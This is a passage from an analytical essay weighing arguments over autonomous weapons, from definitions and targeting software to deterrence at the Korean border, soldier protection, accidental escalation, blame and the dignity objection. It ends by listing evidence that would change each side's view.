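Lundgren and Wood would keep the base definition simple and add that detail in modules. A writer would state which functions the machine performs by itself, how independently it performs them, whether it targets people or objects, and whether it can move. Based on most accounts, a writer would describe Bullfrog as a movable turret that finds and tracks targets by itself, can aim at both drones and people, and waits for a person before firing. This is clumsier than "autonomous" or "in the loop", but it would stop a maker from using one word to impress buyers and another to calm critics.

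Their base definition depends on what designers built a weapon to do when it works properly. A gun with a built-in automatic mode would therefore count as autonomous even if its unit never used that mode, which would remove the overlap between the Pentagon's two categories. The definition would also put a gun that has only ever fired with human approval in the same class as one that never needs approval, so a description of the gun would have to include how its unit uses it.

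### Whether targeting software is a weapon

Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to widen its definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons at them. They argue that the decision to strike is moving from the drone or gun to the software that commands it, so rules that apply only to the weapon that fires would not cover the software making the decision.

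Suppose a base has twenty guns that fire only when they receive a signal. At first, human operators send the signals. The army then installs a command program that compares all the radar tracks, assigns each drone to a gun and sends the signal itself. Because the guns themselves haven't changed, officials who reviewed them one at a time might conclude that all twenty were semi-autonomous, even though nobody approves the targets anymore.

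The proposal would close that gap, though officials might already be able to close it by treating the guns and the program as one weapon system. NATO's glossary, which Lundgren and Wood quote, counts all related equipment and personnel as part of a weapon system. It is harder to settle where the wider definition would end. Bondar and Mande's formal wording covers software that can select and engage targets without a person. But they also say the directive should cover any agent inside the military whose actions "can lead to a kill", which might include a program that only recommends targets or sorts photographs for an analyst. A review that broad would be slow, which conflicts with the report's main complaint that the United States moves too slowly.

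Tan thinks the Pentagon's definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. Tan wants officials to say how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group", and where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fit. But Tan thinks autonomy may eventually lie in a network of connected weapons rather than in any single weapon, which concedes much of what Bondar and Mande want. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether to rewrite the definition or add guidance to it. For the base with twenty guns, either would work if it made clear that a signal from a program does not count as an operator's approval.

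### Whether an automatic gun could deter a war

*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) makes the best-known argument for letting border guns fire without human approval. It argues that wars often begin when leaders expect violence to improve their position and think they are likely to win, so a stronger defence deters attack by making defeat more likely. South Korea has to defend 250 kilometres of border with Seoul only 35 miles behind it, and its soldiers get tired, bored and frightened. Guns that fire without waiting for approval could hold back waves of attackers, or several attacks at once, until reinforcements arrived.

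The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons, listed a lower threshold for armed conflict as its top concern, and the UN investigator Christof Heyns warned in 2013 that war might stop being a last resort. Velez-Green answers that this fear concerns weapons that can attack, whereas a fixed gun with a short range cannot be used to invade. States could also agree on inspections to prove that their guns stay in place.

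That is a good answer for a gun fixed in place, but not for turrets like Bullfrog, which armies buy to mount on vehicles and boats.

A bigger weakness in the argument is that a weapon deters only an enemy who knows or suspects what it can do, and by Velez-Green's own account, South Korea could not admit to an automatic mode. North Korea might assume the mode existed anyway, but the more convincingly South Korea denied it, the less the mode would deter.

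Analysts also have to compare automatic fire with the same gun waiting for approval, since that gun already watches the border without getting tired. Automatic fire would add most during a mass attack. A commander could keep the approval step in peacetime and authorise automatic fire once such an attack began, provided the communication links and the chain of command survived its opening minutes. This would preserve most of the deterrent effect while preventing the gun from firing automatically on a defector in peacetime.

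### Protecting soldiers

Bondar and Mande use an example from the Iran war to argue that machines can protect soldiers' lives. After Iran shot down an American F-15E on 2 April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. Bondar and Mande conclude that it makes economic and moral sense to send machines to the most dangerous places and pull people back, first to remote controls and eventually "onto the loop".

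Moving the operator away from the gun provides most of the protection. An operator already in a bunker is no safer when the gun can fire without approval. Removing approval protects soldiers only in narrower cases, such as when jamming would force an operator to move closer, or when waiting for approval would let a drone reach the people behind the gun. It could also reduce the number of people near the front. CSIS estimates that a single drone strike in Ukraine takes a crew of three to six.

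In *Rosa's Dystopia*, Mills, writing as a US Marine lieutenant, replies that there will be more wars if people no longer fight in them, and that "our families will be the enemy's primary targets". This prediction is hard to test. Like the argument it answers, it is mostly about taking soldiers off the battlefield, which remote control already does, so it gives little reason to prefer a gun that waits for human approval over one that fires without it.

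### Accidental escalation, blame and dignity

Velez-Green's account of deterrence assumes that a gun fires only when somebody attacks. If an automatic gun killed a North Korean soldier who had strayed over the demarcation line, the North would have to guess whether anyone in Seoul had intended the killing. South Korea could truthfully say that nobody gave the order, but a government that had ordered the shot would say the same, so the North might not believe the denial.

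Defenders of automatic guns can reply that frightened soldiers also start firefights, and that a machine feels neither fear nor a wish for revenge. That is a real advantage, particularly at a post where one nervous guard could set off a firefight. However, a line of identical guns can repeat the same mistake. Making them pause after a few engagements might limit the damage, but would weaken them against a mass attack.

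Some worry that a criminal court could not convict anyone. *Warfare* replies that somebody chose to switch the gun on and can answer for that choice. Holding that person responsible is less fair when the software does something that neither the commander nor the testers foresaw.

Keeping an operator to approve firing does not guarantee fairness either. Bode and Watts note that armed forces often hold junior operators responsible for faults in a system's design. An operator with two seconds to decide and a misleading screen may be there mainly to take the blame. Machines could also make some wrongdoing easier to discover. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45% of American soldiers and 60% of Marines said they would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A gun's log could reveal such incidents even if soldiers stayed silent, provided nobody can delete it.

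The objection from dignity applies even if the weapon makes no mistakes. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, quoted in Foreign Policy's *In Defense of Killer Robots* (2015), holds that letting machines make life-or-death decisions "crosses a fundamental moral line". On this view, no one should be killed unless another person has judged it necessary.

Armies already use artillery and mines to kill people whom nobody has individually considered, so a defender of automatic guns can ask why software is different. Campaigners can answer that an artillery crew at least decides to fire on a particular place at a particular time, and that many states have banned anti-personnel mines. A harder argument for campaigners to answer is that an operator who approves a box on a screen in two seconds hasn't considered the person either. If so, dignity requires a much better approval process than many guns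 now allow. The dignity objection has little force against shooting down an uncrewed drone, unless the bullets or wreckage may hit someone.

### What would change each side's mind

The case that the remaining step is small would weaken if a gun that performs well in demonstrations did much worse in a realistic trial than the same gun with an operator. It would strengthen if the gun alone did as well as the gun with an operator in several such trials. The clearest sign of a change in doctrine would be senior Pentagon officials approving an automatic gun for use against people and publishing the test results.

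The claim that approval adds little would be the easiest to check, by hiding harmless test targets among an operator's real alarms. If a unit's operators approved 90 out of 100 test targets, Bode and Watts would be right about that unit. If they approved only five, the approval step would be providing most of the protection its supporters hope for. The West Point experiment suggests a figure of about 30, which would not fully support either side. The test would need to cover both quiet watches and exercises that simulate a mass attack, because the results could be very different.

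Data from a captured V2U could settle part of the dispute over Russia by showing whether the drone chose its target after its last contact with an operator. One drone that did so would prove that Russia had built such a weapon. To show that Russia was "fielding" them, Ukraine would need to find the same evidence in many drones from ordinary units.

Deterrence is much harder to observe, because nobody can count the attacks that a gun prevented. War games could provide some evidence, with one group of officers planning a raid against guns that need human approval to fire and another planning the same raid against guns that don't. If the two groups chose to attack equally often, Velez-Green's case for the automatic mode would be much weaker. Critics who expect escalation would learn more from how governments reacted to the first accidental killing by an automatic border gun.

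Someone who objects on grounds of dignity would object even to a gun that never made a mistake, so no error rate would satisfy them. Evidence about operators could still matter to them, because if records showed that the people approving shots hardly looked at the targets, the objection would also apply to many guns that already require human approval.
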